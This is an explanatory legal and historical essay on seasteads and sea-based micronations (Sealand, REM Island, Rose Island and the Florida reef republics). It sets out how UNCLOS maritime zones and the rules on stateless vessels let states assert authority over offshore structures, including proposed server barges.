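# Seasteads and micronations at sea: how states ended their claims to autonomy, and what this predicts for offshore computing platforms

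## What are seasteads and micronations, and what kind of independence do they seek?

A seastead is a structure at sea for permanent living or work, and the people who build one usually hope to choose their own rules there. A micronation is a self-declared country that acts like a state but has no basis in law. Other states rarely, if ever, recognize it, which would mean accepting it as a state. The two overlap, since several well-known micronations stood on reefs, old forts or platforms, but others occupy farms and flats on land, and some plans for seasteads involve no declaration of independence.

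Since the 1960s, private groups have gone to sea hoping to live or do business outside the reach of governments. Their ventures bear on whether a group can leave the authority of every state by placing people or machines at sea. The answer depends partly on what the group means by leaving, and founders have meant quite different things.

### The word and the movement

The word "seasteading", a play on "homesteading", is older than the movement. World Wide Words' *Seasteading* traces it to the Stratton Report, a 1969 American study on the uses of the sea, which used it for a proposal to lease submerged land on easy terms to small investors for fish farming and recreation.

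Wayne Gramlich, a former Sun Microsystems engineer, is often credited with coining the word "seasteading" in *SeaSteading—Homesteading the High Seas*, a paper he put on the web in 1998. The international lawyer Surabhi Ranganathan, for instance, credits him in *Seasteads, Land grabs and International law*, though she is otherwise a sharp critic of the movement. But in an unfinished sequel, Gramlich, Friedman and House mention a correspondent who told them that the term, and a magazine on the subject, went back to the 1970s.

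Gramlich's contribution was a small, cheap design. Earlier schemes for ocean cities needed enormous sums before anyone could move in. He proposed lashing together empty two-litre soda bottles and covering the raft with plastic sheeting and soil. He later told the libertarian magazine Reason that on the open ocean this was "just a glorified form of suicide" (*20,000 Nations Above the Sea*), but the preference for starting small remained.

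Patri Friedman, a Google engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, found the paper online and discovered that Gramlich lived a few miles away. They wrote a book together, and on 15 April 2008 the Seasteading Institute (2008) announced its founding, with Friedman as executive director and a $500,000 pledge from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Ranganathan names Thiel as a founder alongside Friedman, but the Institute's *The History of TSI* describes him as the funder of a project that Gramlich and Friedman had already begun.

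Friedman and Taylor (2012) state the movement's case most fully in *Seasteading*, a paper that the Institute paid for. They define seasteading as "the establishment of permanent, autonomous communities on the ocean". The important word, "autonomous", can mean several things.

### The argument from exit

In *Dynamic Geography*, Friedman (2002) described government as a badly uncompetitive industry and blamed the cost of switching and the barrier to entry. A citizen who wants a different government has to sell a house, leave a job, get past immigration rules and make new friends in a new culture. Unless the new government is enough of an improvement to justify all that, the citizen stays, and the old government gets no feedback. The barrier to entry is high because states already hold all the land, so anyone who wants to start a new government must first beat an old one. *Beyond Folk Activism*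 (2009), Friedman's essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, listed the ways to do this as a war, an election or a revolution.

Friedman and Taylor argue that reforming existing governments, for example by devolving power or creating free zones, requires the consent of the governments that would lose by it. If governments could be relied on to give up power for the public good, nobody would need competition to discipline them. Friedman and Taylor call this a catch-22. As a way out that requires no government's permission, they propose technology that makes the ocean habitable.

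On this account, the sea makes it easier both to start a government and to leave one, because a founder does not have to conquer anything and heavy objects are cheap to move on water. Friedman imagined cities of detachable floating modules. If the government became oppressive, residents could detach one platform and anchor it a mile away, and others could follow until the old government had nobody left to rule. He thought the threat of leaving would usually be enough to restrain the government. "When leaving is easy, exploitation is difficult," he wrote in 2002. Friedman and Taylor add that a landowner whose government gets worse loses money by selling, whereas the owner of a floating building can tow it to a better jurisdiction and keep most of its value. They also expect benefits on land, because a government that fears losing some of its residents and firms has a reason to treat all of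 them better.

Timothy Lee, a critic of seasteading, finds part of the case for it attractive. Landlords and employers behave because tenants and workers can leave, and seasteading would extend that pressure to governments, an argument he calls "delightfully bottom-up" in *The Problem with Seasteading* (2010). But Friedman and Taylor cite Lee for the objection that work and social ties hold people in place far more than the cost of moving their belongings does. They accept that being able to sail off with one's house would therefore have only a minor effect on competition for residents, and they rest their hopes on businesses instead. This is a considerable retreat from the idea of a city that can float away overnight. A platform of servers with a few technicians would have fewer such ties than a village, though it would still need customers and suppliers ashore.

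Their best historical evidence concerns the Bajau Laut, sea nomads of Southeast Asia who lived entirely on boats until the 1950s, in moorage communities of five to fifty families. Slave raiders threatened them at anchor, so each community allied itself with a coastal lord, who gave protection in return for favourable trade. A community could always move to another lord up the coast, so the lords had to offer decent terms and leave its affairs alone. Mobility let the families choose their protector and get better terms, but they still had to bargain with a ruler on land.

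The harder problem is how existing states will respond to a newcomer. If governments are firms protecting a comfortable market, the theory predicts that they will try to keep competitors out. Gramlich and colleagues read the fate of the Republic of Minerva, a micronation on a Pacific reef, as a case of nations defending their "cartel status", and concluded that a seastead should float and be ready to move. In 2009 Friedman conceded that interference by states was one of the two greatest risks, along with the expense and danger of the sea. By 2012 he and Taylor said more bluntly that seasteads have little chance of survival if the world's governments decide that they dislike competition.

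Their remedy is for seasteaders to respect the law, avoid enraging coastal states and choose trades that no government has a record of suppressing. They rule out anonymous digital banking, for example, because it would enable money laundering. This is sensible advice, but a community that chooses its businesses according to what its neighbours will tolerate gives up some of the freedom it went to sea for.

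### Three different aims

Some seasteaders want to found a country. Others want a special deal from an existing country, or only want to operate where one particular rule doesn't apply.

A claim of sovereignty is an assertion that a place is a state or belongs to no state. Roy Bates, a former British army major, made such a claim on 2 September 1967, when he declared a disused wartime fort off the English coast to be the Principality of Sealand. *Micronations and the Search for Sovereignty*, by Hobbs and Williams, opens with this episode.

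The Australian legal scholars Hobbs and Williams, in *Micronations*, define micronations as self-declared countries that "perform and mimic acts of sovereignty" and copy many of the customs of real countries, but have no basis in domestic or international law and rarely win recognition. This definition excludes microstates such as Liechtenstein, which are small but real countries. It also excludes secessionist movements and Indigenous nations, whose claims have some historical foundation, and communes, which do not use the language of statehood. In 2021, Hobbs and Williams's *Micronations and Statehood* counted around 130 micronations, in addition to many that existed only online. Some founders do not want to govern, but to call themselves king, sell stamps and titles, or protest against a law.

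Negotiated autonomy is a set of special rules that a host state grants to a place inside its own territory or waters. The Seasteading Institute sought this in January 2017, when it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia for a floating complex in the territorial waters there, under a "special governing framework". Ranganathan observes that this is the same arrangement any special economic zone has, a set of concessions agreed with the host. The autonomy comes from the host's authority, so seeking it does not challenge that authority.

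Regulatory avoidance, a more modest aim still, means choosing a location to escape particular rules or permits without denying that some state has authority. Friedman and Taylor describe Blueseed, a company that planned a floating base for start-ups a short ferry ride from Silicon Valley, where foreign entrepreneurs could meet investors without an American work visa. The company did not need to found a new country to do this. However, a state can extend its rules to such places. Before the Second World War, casino ships operated just outside American waters. The US government shut some of them down even though they were beyond its territorial limits, and after the war it made it a crime to own a gambling ship or ferry people to one.

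Each aim required something different from states. Bates needed Britain to accept his country, or at least to leave it alone. The Seasteading Institute needed one government to sign an agreement and honor it, and Blueseed needed American officials not to extend their rules a few miles out to sea.

Even careful writers confuse these categories. Hobbs and Williams's survey groups the French Polynesian project with Minerva under "new country projects". The term fits Minerva, whose founders declared independence, but not a complex that was to lie in French Polynesian waters with the government's agreement.

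The movement has also been inconsistent about how much independence it seeks. Opinio Juris' *Seasteading* (2008), a post on an international law blog, described the goal as floating city-states, "independent and sovereign". Four years later Friedman and Taylor wrote that legal sovereignty might be desirable one day, but that the medium-term goal was autonomy in practice. The seasteaders' legal adviser, Jorge Schmidt, had already told Reason that full sovereignty might never come. He advised registering with a country that sells the use of its flag and asks little in return. He questioned the need to go further if such a fee bought 95 percent of what seasteaders wanted.

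### What it takes to be a state

For a group that does claim sovereignty, the usual test is a treaty that American governments signed in Uruguay in 1933. Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933) sets out four qualifications for a state:

- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- a government
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states

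Lawyers generally regard this as the standard definition, as the American Society of International Law's *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* notes, but they disagree about how good it is. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, criticises the criteria as rigid. Hobbs and Williams find them flexible, and the examples support their view. Vatican City is a state with about 800 people on 0.17 square miles, and Somalia remained a state when it had no effective government. No rule sets a minimum territory or population, so being tiny does not by itself disqualify a micronation from statehood.

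A micronation does not control its territory in the way statehood requires. Hobbs and Williams rely on James Crawford, whose book on the creation of states is the standard work. Crawford holds that a state needs a government in general control of its territory, to the exclusion of others. A founder may live on a platform for decades and still lack this control, because a recognised state disputes the founder's authority even while it tolerates the founder's presence.

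Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state needs recognition to exist. On the constitutive view, a state does not exist until other states recognise it. On the declaratory view, it exists as soon as it meets the criteria for statehood, and recognition merely acknowledges the fact. Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention follows the declaratory view, making a state's political existence "independent of recognition". This wording appeals to micronations that no government will recognise. The Kingdom of Ruritania, of Stone Mountain, Georgia, for example, calls itself a nation under the Convention.

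The declaratory view is logical, because if recognition made states, a country that half the world accepted would both exist and not exist. In practice, however, recognition has not always followed the criteria. During the First World War, France recognised Poland and Czechoslovakia before either possessed any territory. Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991, arguably met every criterion, yet no state had recognised it when Hobbs and Williams made their survey. Crawford takes a middle position, that in borderline cases recognition can be good evidence that an entity meets the criteria. Recognition also affects the fourth criterion, the capacity for foreign relations, since a government that nobody will deal with has trouble showing that capacity.

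A handful of people on a platform do not qualify as a state under either theory of recognition. If recognition creates states, they fail because no state has recognized them. If it only acknowledges states that already exist, they must still show a government that controls its territory and keeps others out. The law sets no minimum population, but a dozen residents are too few to keep out a navy or even a determined coastguard. A platform that held only machines would have an even weaker claim because it would have no population.

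Hobbs and Williams accept that a micronation could become a state, whether or not other states recognised it, if it built a working government over territory that no state lawfully claims. At sea, that possibility depends on whether the law leaves any such territory to take.

### The main ventures

The enthusiasts' site micronations.wiki describes a boom in sea-based micronations between 1964 and 1973. A second wave followed the founding of the Seasteading Institute. The principal cases, by date, are:

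- 1967: the Principality of Sealand, on a wartime fort in the North Sea
- 1968: the Republic of Rose Island, on a platform off the Italian coast
- 1972: the Republic of Minerva, on reefs in the South Pacific
- 2017–2018: the Seasteading Institute's agreement with French Polynesia
- 2019: a seastead off Phuket, Thailand

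## Which state has authority over a structure at sea?

A micronation could become a state only on territory that no state lawfully claims, and there is almost none at sea. The law divides the sea into zones measured outward from the coast. In the nearest zone, the coastal state has much the same powers as on land. Those powers shrink with distance, and on the open ocean a vessel is under the authority of the state that registered it.

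Most of the rules are in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which came into force in 1994. The United States has never ratified it, but accepts most of it as customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. This includes the rules on flags and boarding, according to Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas*, a guide to the American seizure of an oil tanker in December 2025.

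### From the coast to the high seas

The territorial sea may extend up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the baseline, which is normally the low-water line along the coast. Under Article 2 of UNCLOS, the coastal state is sovereign there over the water, the air above it and the seabed beneath, so it can license, inspect or tow away a platform. Foreign ships may pass through, but Article 18 requires their passage to be "continuous and expeditious", with stops only for ordinary navigation, emergencies or rescue. This right of passage does not cover a barge that moors for a year to house people or servers.

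In the contiguous zone, which may extend to 24 miles, the coastal state can enforce its customs, tax, immigration and health laws, but only to prevent or punish breaches in its territory or territorial sea (Article 33). Officers could use this power to stop a boat carrying untaxed goods from a platform to the shore. The power does not by itself cover what people do on the platform, but the coastal state can usually rely on its exclusive economic zone (EEZ) for that. The EEZ begins at the same 12-mile line and may extend to 200 miles.

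States created the EEZ largely because of fish and oil, but its rule on structures matters most to seasteaders. Article 56 gives the coastal state jurisdiction over artificial islands, installations and structures in the zone. Under Article 60, only the coastal state may build or authorise artificial islands, installations with an economic purpose, and any installations that may interfere with its rights in the zone. Its exclusive jurisdiction over them includes customs, tax, health, safety and immigration laws, which are many of the rules seasteaders hope to avoid.

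The wording of Article 60 may exempt some private homes. A floating house like the one the Thai navy removed off Phuket in 2019 is arguably not an artificial island, and living in it is not obviously an economic purpose. Oude Elferink (2013), in *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures*, attributes the article's limits mostly to maritime states that wanted to place military devices in other states' zones. He adds that the test of possible interference leaves the coastal state some discretion, so a government that dislikes the house can claim that it interferes with fishing. A platform that runs servers for paying customers has an economic purpose, so it would not qualify for this exemption.

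Article 60 requires the removal of abandoned or disused installations, but does not mention unauthorised ones. The state's power to remove those presumably follows from its exclusive jurisdiction, since its right to authorise construction would otherwise have little effect. A floating structure cannot always escape by leaving the zone. If a foreign ship breaks the coastal state's EEZ rules, Article 111 allows the state to pursue it onto the high seas, provided that the chase begins inside the zone and is not interrupted. Friedman's detachable platforms would rarely escape such a pursuit, because they move only at the speed of a tow.

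The coastal state's rights over the seabed can reach further still. Its legal continental shelf extends to 200 miles, and in some places to 350 miles or more where the natural edge of the continent continues under water. The water above the shelf beyond 200 miles is high seas, but Article 80 applies the rules on artificial islands and installations to the shelf, and Article 81 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorise drilling there "for all purposes". A platform on drilled piles 250 miles out could therefore still need a permit, even if nobody was using the site, because under Article 77 these rights do not depend on occupation or on any proclamation.

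The high seas begin beyond the EEZ. Article 87 gives states the freedom to construct artificial islands and other installations there, just as Article 90 gives them the right to sail ships. Private people have no freedom to build under the treaty, including those who want to found a country. If the new country really were a state, Article 89 would bar it from claiming sovereignty over the sea around it, as it bars every state from claiming any part of the high seas. The founder could limit the claim to the platform, but the country would then have no waters of its own.

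In *Is seasteading the high seas a legal possibility?*, Fateh draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same articles. He argues that because the treaties address only states, they do not prohibit a private community from existing in international waters. No article of UNCLOS bans seasteads by name, but a community that the treaty does not address also gets no rights from it. The treaty does address private groups on one point, since Article 137 forbids any state or "natural or juridical person" to appropriate the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

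Authority over a ship on the high seas depends on where it is registered. Each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, though Article 91 calls for a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. Article 92 allows a ship to sail under only one flag and normally gives that flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. Article 94 requires the flag state to have the ship surveyed, ensure that its crew is qualified and investigate serious accidents.

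A seastead that followed Jorge Schmidt's advice and registered with an undemanding country would thus have a fairly distant regulator, but it would also depend on that country's goodwill. Panama, for example, struck the tanker Jin Hui off its register after the European Union sanctioned the ship. The tanker then broadcast a Syrian flag, Syria denied having registered it, and Sweden detained it in May 2026, according to *‘Statelessness’ and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*, a study from the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian research institute.

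### Why a platform has no waters of its own

An artificial island has no territorial sea, although a natural island of any size does, because Article 121 defines an island as a "naturally formed area of land" that is above water at high tide. Under Article 60, artificial islands and installations do not have that status. Otherwise, any state could push its borders outward by dumping sand, and a single barge could have a territorial sea of about 1,550 square kilometres. An installation in an EEZ can have at most a safety zone, normally no more than 500 metres wide, which the coastal state, not the owner, establishes.

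Reclaiming land extends the waters of a state that already has a coast, but it gives no waters to a group that starts from open water. Oude Elferink notes that the baseline of the Netherlands moved seaward when the Dutch enlarged the port of Rotterdam with the reclaimed land of the Maasvlakte.

Low-tide elevations are more tempting to founders because a builder has to raise them only a little to keep them dry. These are reefs and banks that are above water at low tide and submerged at high tide. Under Article 13 of UNCLOS, such a feature can extend the coastal state's territorial sea if it lies within 12 miles of the mainland or an island. Further out, it has no territorial sea.

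In 2001, in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the International Court of Justice said only that the existing rules did not justify treating low-tide elevations as territory in the same sense as islands. It went further in 2012, in *Nicaragua v. Colombia*, holding that states cannot appropriate them, although a coastal state's sovereignty over its territorial sea extends to the low-tide elevations within it.

In the 2016 arbitration between the Philippines and China, the tribunal judged each reef by its natural condition, before anyone had built on it. It found that China had broken Articles 60 and 80 of UNCLOS by building on Mischief Reef, a low-tide elevation in the Philippine EEZ, without Philippine permission. China rejected the ruling, and its strong navy helped it keep the island it had built despite its weak legal claim. Private founders have had neither legal support nor a navy to help them keep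 their structures.

### Ship or installation?

In an EEZ, which state controls a platform can depend on whether it counts as a ship or an installation. A foreign ship has freedom of navigation there and remains mainly under its flag state's authority. An installation with an economic purpose needs the coastal state's permission. An owner would therefore prefer the platform to count as a ship, while a coastal state that objects to it would prefer to call it an installation.

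UNCLOS defines neither "artificial island" nor "installation". According to Oude Elferink, delegates to the drafting conference tried several times to define "installations" and failed. In his view, an artificial island consists of material piled on the seabed, so a floating "island" does not qualify. How a mobile craft is classified may depend on whether it has its own propulsion, how it operates and what activity the rule in question regulates. Classification can also vary between treaties, since a convention on oil pollution counts platforms as vessels. It would be hard to argue that a barge moored for five years while running servers was a ship exercising its freedom of navigation, even if it had an engine.

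In a 2023 blog post, the law-of-the-sea researcher Louis McDonough Monroy examined which state would have authority over the sovereign computing barges that Del Complex proposed for the high seas. He argues that if the barges are artificial islands or installations, they fall under the state that builds or deploys them, and if they are ships, they fall under the state that registers them. If the ships are unregistered, they are stateless, and he thinks every state may then be free to enforce its laws on them.

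McDonough Monroy's argument about installations is the weaker part. He infers from Articles 208 and 214 of UNCLOS, which concern pollution, that a state always has jurisdiction over an installation on the high seas. But those articles deal with structures already under a coastal state's jurisdiction, in the EEZ or on the continental shelf. They do not establish who governs a platform that a private group floats beyond both areas without any state's backing. He concedes that the treaty does not address artificial islands on the high seas that lie outside any state's jurisdiction.

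The treaty has no rule that settles which state has authority over an unregistered installation on the high seas, beyond any continental shelf. The high-seas provisions contain nothing as detailed as Article 60, only a general duty on states to respect one another's interests. One scholar, Oude Elferink, suggests working out that duty by starting from the rules for installations in the EEZ and for seabed mining. Article 110 gives a right to board ships but does not mention installations. Article 109 does refer to the state where an installation is registered, but only for unauthorised broadcasting.

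The treaty's silence means that no particular state has a duty to govern an unregistered platform, but it does not oblige states to leave the platform alone. A flag protects a ship because anyone who boards it without good reason wrongs the flag state, which can protest, sue or send a warship. An unregistered platform has no flag state to respond. If a navy boarded it, the owners could appeal to their home governments, but the navy might belong to one of them.

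### What a state may do to a stateless vessel

The text is somewhat clearer if the platform counts as a ship. Under Article 110, a warship may stop a foreign ship on the high seas when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. Officers first check the ship's documents and may examine it further if they remain suspicious. If the suspicions prove unfounded, the ship may be entitled to compensation.

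The article does not cover what happens when the suspicion proves correct. The National Maritime Foundation study points out that other articles authorise arrest and seizure for piracy and unauthorised broadcasting, but none does so for statelessness. Governments have taken two approaches, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Legal framework* calls the "Any State" and "Nexus State" theories. Under the "Any State" theory, a ship that belongs to no state has no state's protection, so every state may treat it as its own. The "Nexus State" theory requires some connection between the ship and the state that acts, such as the nationality of the crew or the owners.

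The United States has long taken the broad view. In 1982 an American appeals court called vessels without nationality "international pariahs" and "floating sanctuaries from authority". Just Security finds that state practice is divided and that both positions are legally supportable. McDonough Monroy's claim about enforcement by all states is therefore defensible, but not settled law.

The dispute now matters in practice because of the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry oil in defiance of sanctions, often under false flags. On 1 December 2026, Spanish sailors serving with a European Union force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea. They photographed its papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it sail on, according to the shipping news site gCaptain (*EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026).

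Britain went further in June 2026, when Royal Marines and National Crime Agency officers boarded the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel. The operation lasted six hours, according to the Royal Navy (2026). The ship officially flew Cameroon's flag, but the government relied on the rules for stateless vessels, according to The Aviationist's *UK Seizes Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker in the English Channel* (2026). Schuler's *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (2026) reported that more than five months later, the Smyrtos was still anchored off southern England with over 113,000 tonnes of oil on board.

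In December 2025, the US Coast Guard seized a tanker called the Skipper under a federal judge's warrant, for possible breaches of American law. Guyana denied having registered the ship. *Stretching the Law of the Sea*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT World Research Centre, accepts that the boarding may have been defensible but calls the seizure and forfeiture an overreach. More than 20 governments agreed in Paris on 4 December 2026 to step up boardings, but the agreement created no new legal authority to seize ships (gCaptain, *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings*, 2026).

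A valid flag can still limit other states' jurisdiction. Finland detained the Eagle S, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, in December 2024. A Helsinki court later dismissed the prosecution for lack of jurisdiction, and the Finnish state had to pay €192,722 of the defendants' legal costs, according to the National Maritime Foundation.

A state could therefore lawfully board an unflagged seastead that counted as a ship, but what happened next would depend on which state boarded it. A tanker like the Soufia 1 may have little connection with the state whose navy stops it, and it soon moves on, whereas a seastead stays in place and its residents and owners nearly always have a nationality. So even on the narrow theory, at least one state could probably act against it.

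### Authority over people and companies

A state keeps authority over its citizens and companies wherever they go. As Just Security explains, a state may make laws for conduct abroad if it has a sufficient connection with that conduct, such as the nationality of the offender or victim, or an effect on the state's own interests. It generally may not send its police into another country to enforce those laws. An unregistered platform on the high seas is not in another country, so this limit largely does not apply.

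Usually the state would not need to go to sea. It could fine the company that owns the platform, freeze its bank account or arrest a director who returned home. UNCLOS also relies on nationality in several places. After a collision on the high seas, the flag state or the responsible officer's state of nationality can prosecute the officer (Article 97), and states must regulate how their own nationals fish there (Article 117). According to Ranganathan, the Seasteading Institute acknowledged that its project in French Polynesia could not free seasteaders from international law or the laws of their home states.

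This kind of authority is limited because many national laws apply only inside the state's borders or its zones at sea. A citizen beyond those areas does not break these laws unless the legislature has extended them. Avoiding regulation by moving offshore depends on such gaps, but the legislature can close them, as happened with the casino ships off the American coast.

If a computing platform sends its data by undersea cable, the cable has to come ashore somewhere, and Article 79 preserves the coastal state's right to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea.

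### One platform at four distances

Suppose a company from country B moors an unregistered, engineless barge full of servers off country A and staffs it with technicians from country C. Country A has claimed every maritime zone the law allows, no other country's coast is nearby, and nobody has asked for permission.

| Distance from A's coast | Zone | Who can act because of the location, and on what ground |
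|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | Territorial sea | A, as sovereign (Article 2). It can license, inspect or remove the barge. |
| 14 miles | Contiguous zone and EEZ | A, through its exclusive jurisdiction over economic installations (Article 60). It can also stop boats to enforce customs, tax, immigration and health laws (Article 33). |
| 150 miles | EEZ | A, under Article 60. |
| 250 miles | High seas, possibly above A's continental shelf | A, if the barge counts as an installation on its shelf (Article 80). If it counts as a ship, any state's warship may board it to check its nationality (Article 110), and states dispute what may follow. |

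At all four distances, B can regulate the company and C can regulate its own citizens. At 250 miles, these may be the strongest grounds any state has for exercising authority.

The owners gain almost nothing in law by moving from 14 miles to 150, and every spare part and change of crew has to travel ten times as far. The important boundary is at 200 miles, but the moorings could cause legal problems even beyond it. McDonough Monroy treats the continental shelf as no obstacle to floating structures, but the law is less clear for a barge anchored to A's shelf than for one that drifts or holds its position with engines.

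Registering the barge with a fourth country, D, would help the owners most at 250 miles. If the barge qualified as a ship, other states could no longer board it for being stateless, and D would have exclusive jurisdiction over it, with few exceptions. At 150 miles, the owners would still need A's permission if the barge was really an installation, even if it flew D's flag.

### Rules newer than the first ventures

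Fewer rules would have applied to the same barge in 1967. Article 6 of the *Convention on the High Seas* (1958) already required ships to sail under one flag and placed them under the exclusive jurisdiction of the flag state, in nearly the same words as UNCLOS. Another 1958 convention, in force from 1964, gave coastal states rights over the continental shelf and over installations for exploiting its resources.

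But no treaty yet provided for an EEZ, so coastal states had no general power over artificial islands out to 200 miles. The 1958 conventions also did not set the width of the territorial sea, and many states claimed only three miles. The conventions did not list statelessness as a ground for boarding a ship, or mention artificial islands among the freedoms of the high seas. States signed UNCLOS, which added all these rules, in 1982, but it did not take effect until 1994.

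Off many coasts in the 1960s, then, a barge just five miles out was on the high seas. Its owners could argue with some reason that the nearest government had no authority over that location, and a government that wanted them gone needed another legal basis for removing them.

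## How did states deal with the first offshore platforms in the 1960s?

In 1964 the Netherlands passed a law that let it act against a television station on a steel-legged platform off Noordwijk. Italy and the United States later stopped attempts to found countries just outside their territorial seas, and neither passed a new law to do so. Ships were harder to act against because foreign flags protected them, so governments targeted the people who supplied them.

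### REM Island

Broadcasting in most of Europe at the time was a state monopoly with almost no advertising. In 1963 six people formed a company to get around the Dutch monopoly, with the shipbuilder Cornelis Verolme as main backer, according to offshoreradio.info's *REM Island Project* (2023). A yard in Cork, Ireland, built the platform, REM Island, and assembly at sea began on 16 May 1964. The site was about six miles offshore, outside the Dutch territorial sea, which was then three miles wide. The company wanted to avoid regulation so that it could sell advertising around American series such as Mister Ed and Ben Casey. It did not claim sovereignty.

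The government introduced a bill against the station in parliament in early April, before the platform off Noordwijk existed, according to offshoreradio.info's *Sneller dan verwacht* (2023). Radio broadcasts began on 29 July and television on 12 August, according to the same site's *REM eiland*. The lower house passed the bill on 17 September by 114 votes to 9, and the Queen signed it on 3 December.

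Article 2 of the *Wet installaties Noordzee* (1964), or North Sea Installations Act, applies Dutch criminal law to anyone who commits an offence on an installation fixed to the Dutch part of the North Sea shelf, outside territorial waters. Article 3 allows the government to extend other Dutch laws to such installations by decree. Within days, the *Besluit van 8 december 1964* (1964) and two companion decrees gave police the same powers on sea installations as on land and extended the Telegraph and Telephone Act of 1904 to them. For criminal jurisdiction, the platform now counted as part of Amsterdam.

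International law offered the Dutch little help, as Robertson (1982) explains in *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*. The 1958 convention on the continental shelf covered only installations for exploiting natural resources, so it did not apply to a television mast. In 1959 the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for radio frequencies, had banned broadcasting from ships, aircraft and other floating or airborne objects outside national territory, but its rule did not mention structures standing on the seabed.

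The government therefore relied on an argument from an advisory commission of lawyers. The commission accepted that no state owns the high seas, but argued that international law does not require states to tolerate a place with no law, so a state may apply its own law there. It also argued that a state may act beyond its territory to protect certain legal interests, including its control of the airwaves. If several states could act, the commission gave priority to the nearest coastal state.

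The last step is the most doubtful. Robertson thinks that a state that had authorised such a platform would have had an equally good claim to govern it. But no state had authorised REM Island, so none could make that argument.

Shortly after sunrise on 17 December 1964, three navy helicopters brought state police to the platform. According to Knot's *42 jaar bleef het REM platform op zee bestaan* (2023), the commander, Captain Gerritsen, landed on the very edge of the deck to avoid a live aerial. The crew neither resisted nor helped, so he had to work out how to switch off the transmitter himself. The police found nine men but arrested none of them. They sealed the equipment, removed its vital parts and finished by half past twelve.

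The owners had tried to protect themselves with foreign companies. A Panamanian firm owned the platform, and a few days before the raid the station passed to High Seas Television, a London company. The owner of a taxi business had founded the company the month before, and its two shareholders had put in a pound each. Both firms protested to the Dutch government, and High Seas Television's director said that the raid had no force in international law. But no state took up the complaint, Robertson notes, and without a state's support the foreign registration gave the owners very little protection.

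Prosecutors dropped the case on 27 July 1965, after the company promised in writing to give up illegal television broadcasts to the Netherlands. They also pointed out that the suspects lived in several countries, that the company had installed the transmitters before the law forbade them, and that the illegal broadcasts had lasted no more than four days. The government had stopped the broadcasts without having to defend its theory at a trial.

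The Dutch state did not object to the platform itself. The owners asked three million guilders for it in 1965 but found no buyer, and by 1970 upkeep was costing them 35,000 guilders a month. The state eventually bought it for 400,000 guilders and by November 1974 had turned it into a station for measuring waves and weather. The platform stood at sea for 42 years and has housed a restaurant in Amsterdam since 2011.

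During the station's last weeks, its staff started a broadcasting association called TROS, and 230,000 people had signed up by the end of December. TROS applied for airtime on the regular network and later became an established Dutch broadcaster.

### Rose Island

In 1968 Giorgio Rosa, an engineer from Bologna, declared his offshore platform the independent Republic of Rose Island, with Esperanto as its official language. The platform stood on steel piles about 11.6 kilometres off Rimini, some 500 metres beyond the six nautical miles of territorial waters that Italy then claimed.

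Italy used its existing police and administrative powers. Its forces occupied Rosa's platform within about two months of his declaration of independence, and the navy demolished it with explosives in February 1969. Rosa was an Italian citizen and his platform depended on the Italian shore, so Italy had power over him regardless of the status of the surrounding water. Declaring independence did not change his nationality or give any other government a reason to object on his behalf.

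The Dutch could leave REM Island standing because they objected only to its broadcasts, which stopped once the transmitter was off. Rosa's claim depended on the platform existing, which may be why Italy did not just lock it up.

### Two republics on the Florida reefs

In 1962 William Anderson claimed Triumph Reef, Long Reef and a few nearby reefs, and advertised his claim in American and British newspapers. He planned to build a marina, a hotel and a casino. Triumph and Long Reefs lie about four and a half miles off Elliott Key, an island near Miami, and the American territorial sea was then three miles wide. The reefs' highest points show only briefly, at low tide.

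Anderson and the Bahamian company that took over his claim, Atlantis Development Corporation, first asked state and federal authorities for permission. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, described the replies in *Atlantis Development Corp. v. United States* (1967). Florida answered that the reefs were outside the state's boundaries. The Interior Department said it had no jurisdiction. The State Department wrote in November 1962 that the area was high seas, which no country could subject to its sovereignty.

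Atlantis then spent about $50,000 on surveys and four prefabricated buildings. A hurricane destroyed three of the buildings in September 1963. Soon afterwards the company learned that the Army Corps of Engineers, which licenses construction in navigable waters, thought that building on the reefs needed its permission after all.

A rival group, Louis Ray and a contracting firm, then began sinking caissons (watertight boxes) on the reefs and filling them with dredged material to make land for a Grand Capri Republic. Atlantis, which planned a country called Atlantis, Isle of Gold, complained to the government that Ray was trespassing and urged it to sue him. The government sued Ray in 1965, on grounds that ruled out both countries. Atlantis had to go to the appeals court to join the case.

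In *United States v. Ray* (1969), Chief Judge Fulton of the Southern District of Florida banned two groups from building on reefs on the outer continental shelf because neither had a permit from the Secretary of the Army. Congress had extended the Secretary's power to prevent obstructions to navigation so that it covered fixed structures there. Fulton rejected the government's other claim, that the groups were trespassing, because the United States did not own the reefs.

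On appeal, in *United States of America v. Louis M. Ray* (1970), the Fifth Circuit accepted both grounds. It agreed that the United States did not own the reefs, but held that the government could seek an injunction without owning them. Since the reefs were under water at high tide, they were seabed and part of the continental shelf. Under the 1958 convention, only the coastal state may exploit the shelf's natural resources, which include living things that stay fixed to the bottom, such as coral. Dredging was smothering the coral, so the government could ask a court to stop it.

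The State Department had been right in 1962 that the water was high seas. But the builders needed the seabed, where the government had rights that it did not mention in its letters telling them it had no jurisdiction. Both projects failed despite these letters. The court made the injunction permanent, and Congress had meanwhile included both reefs in a national monument.

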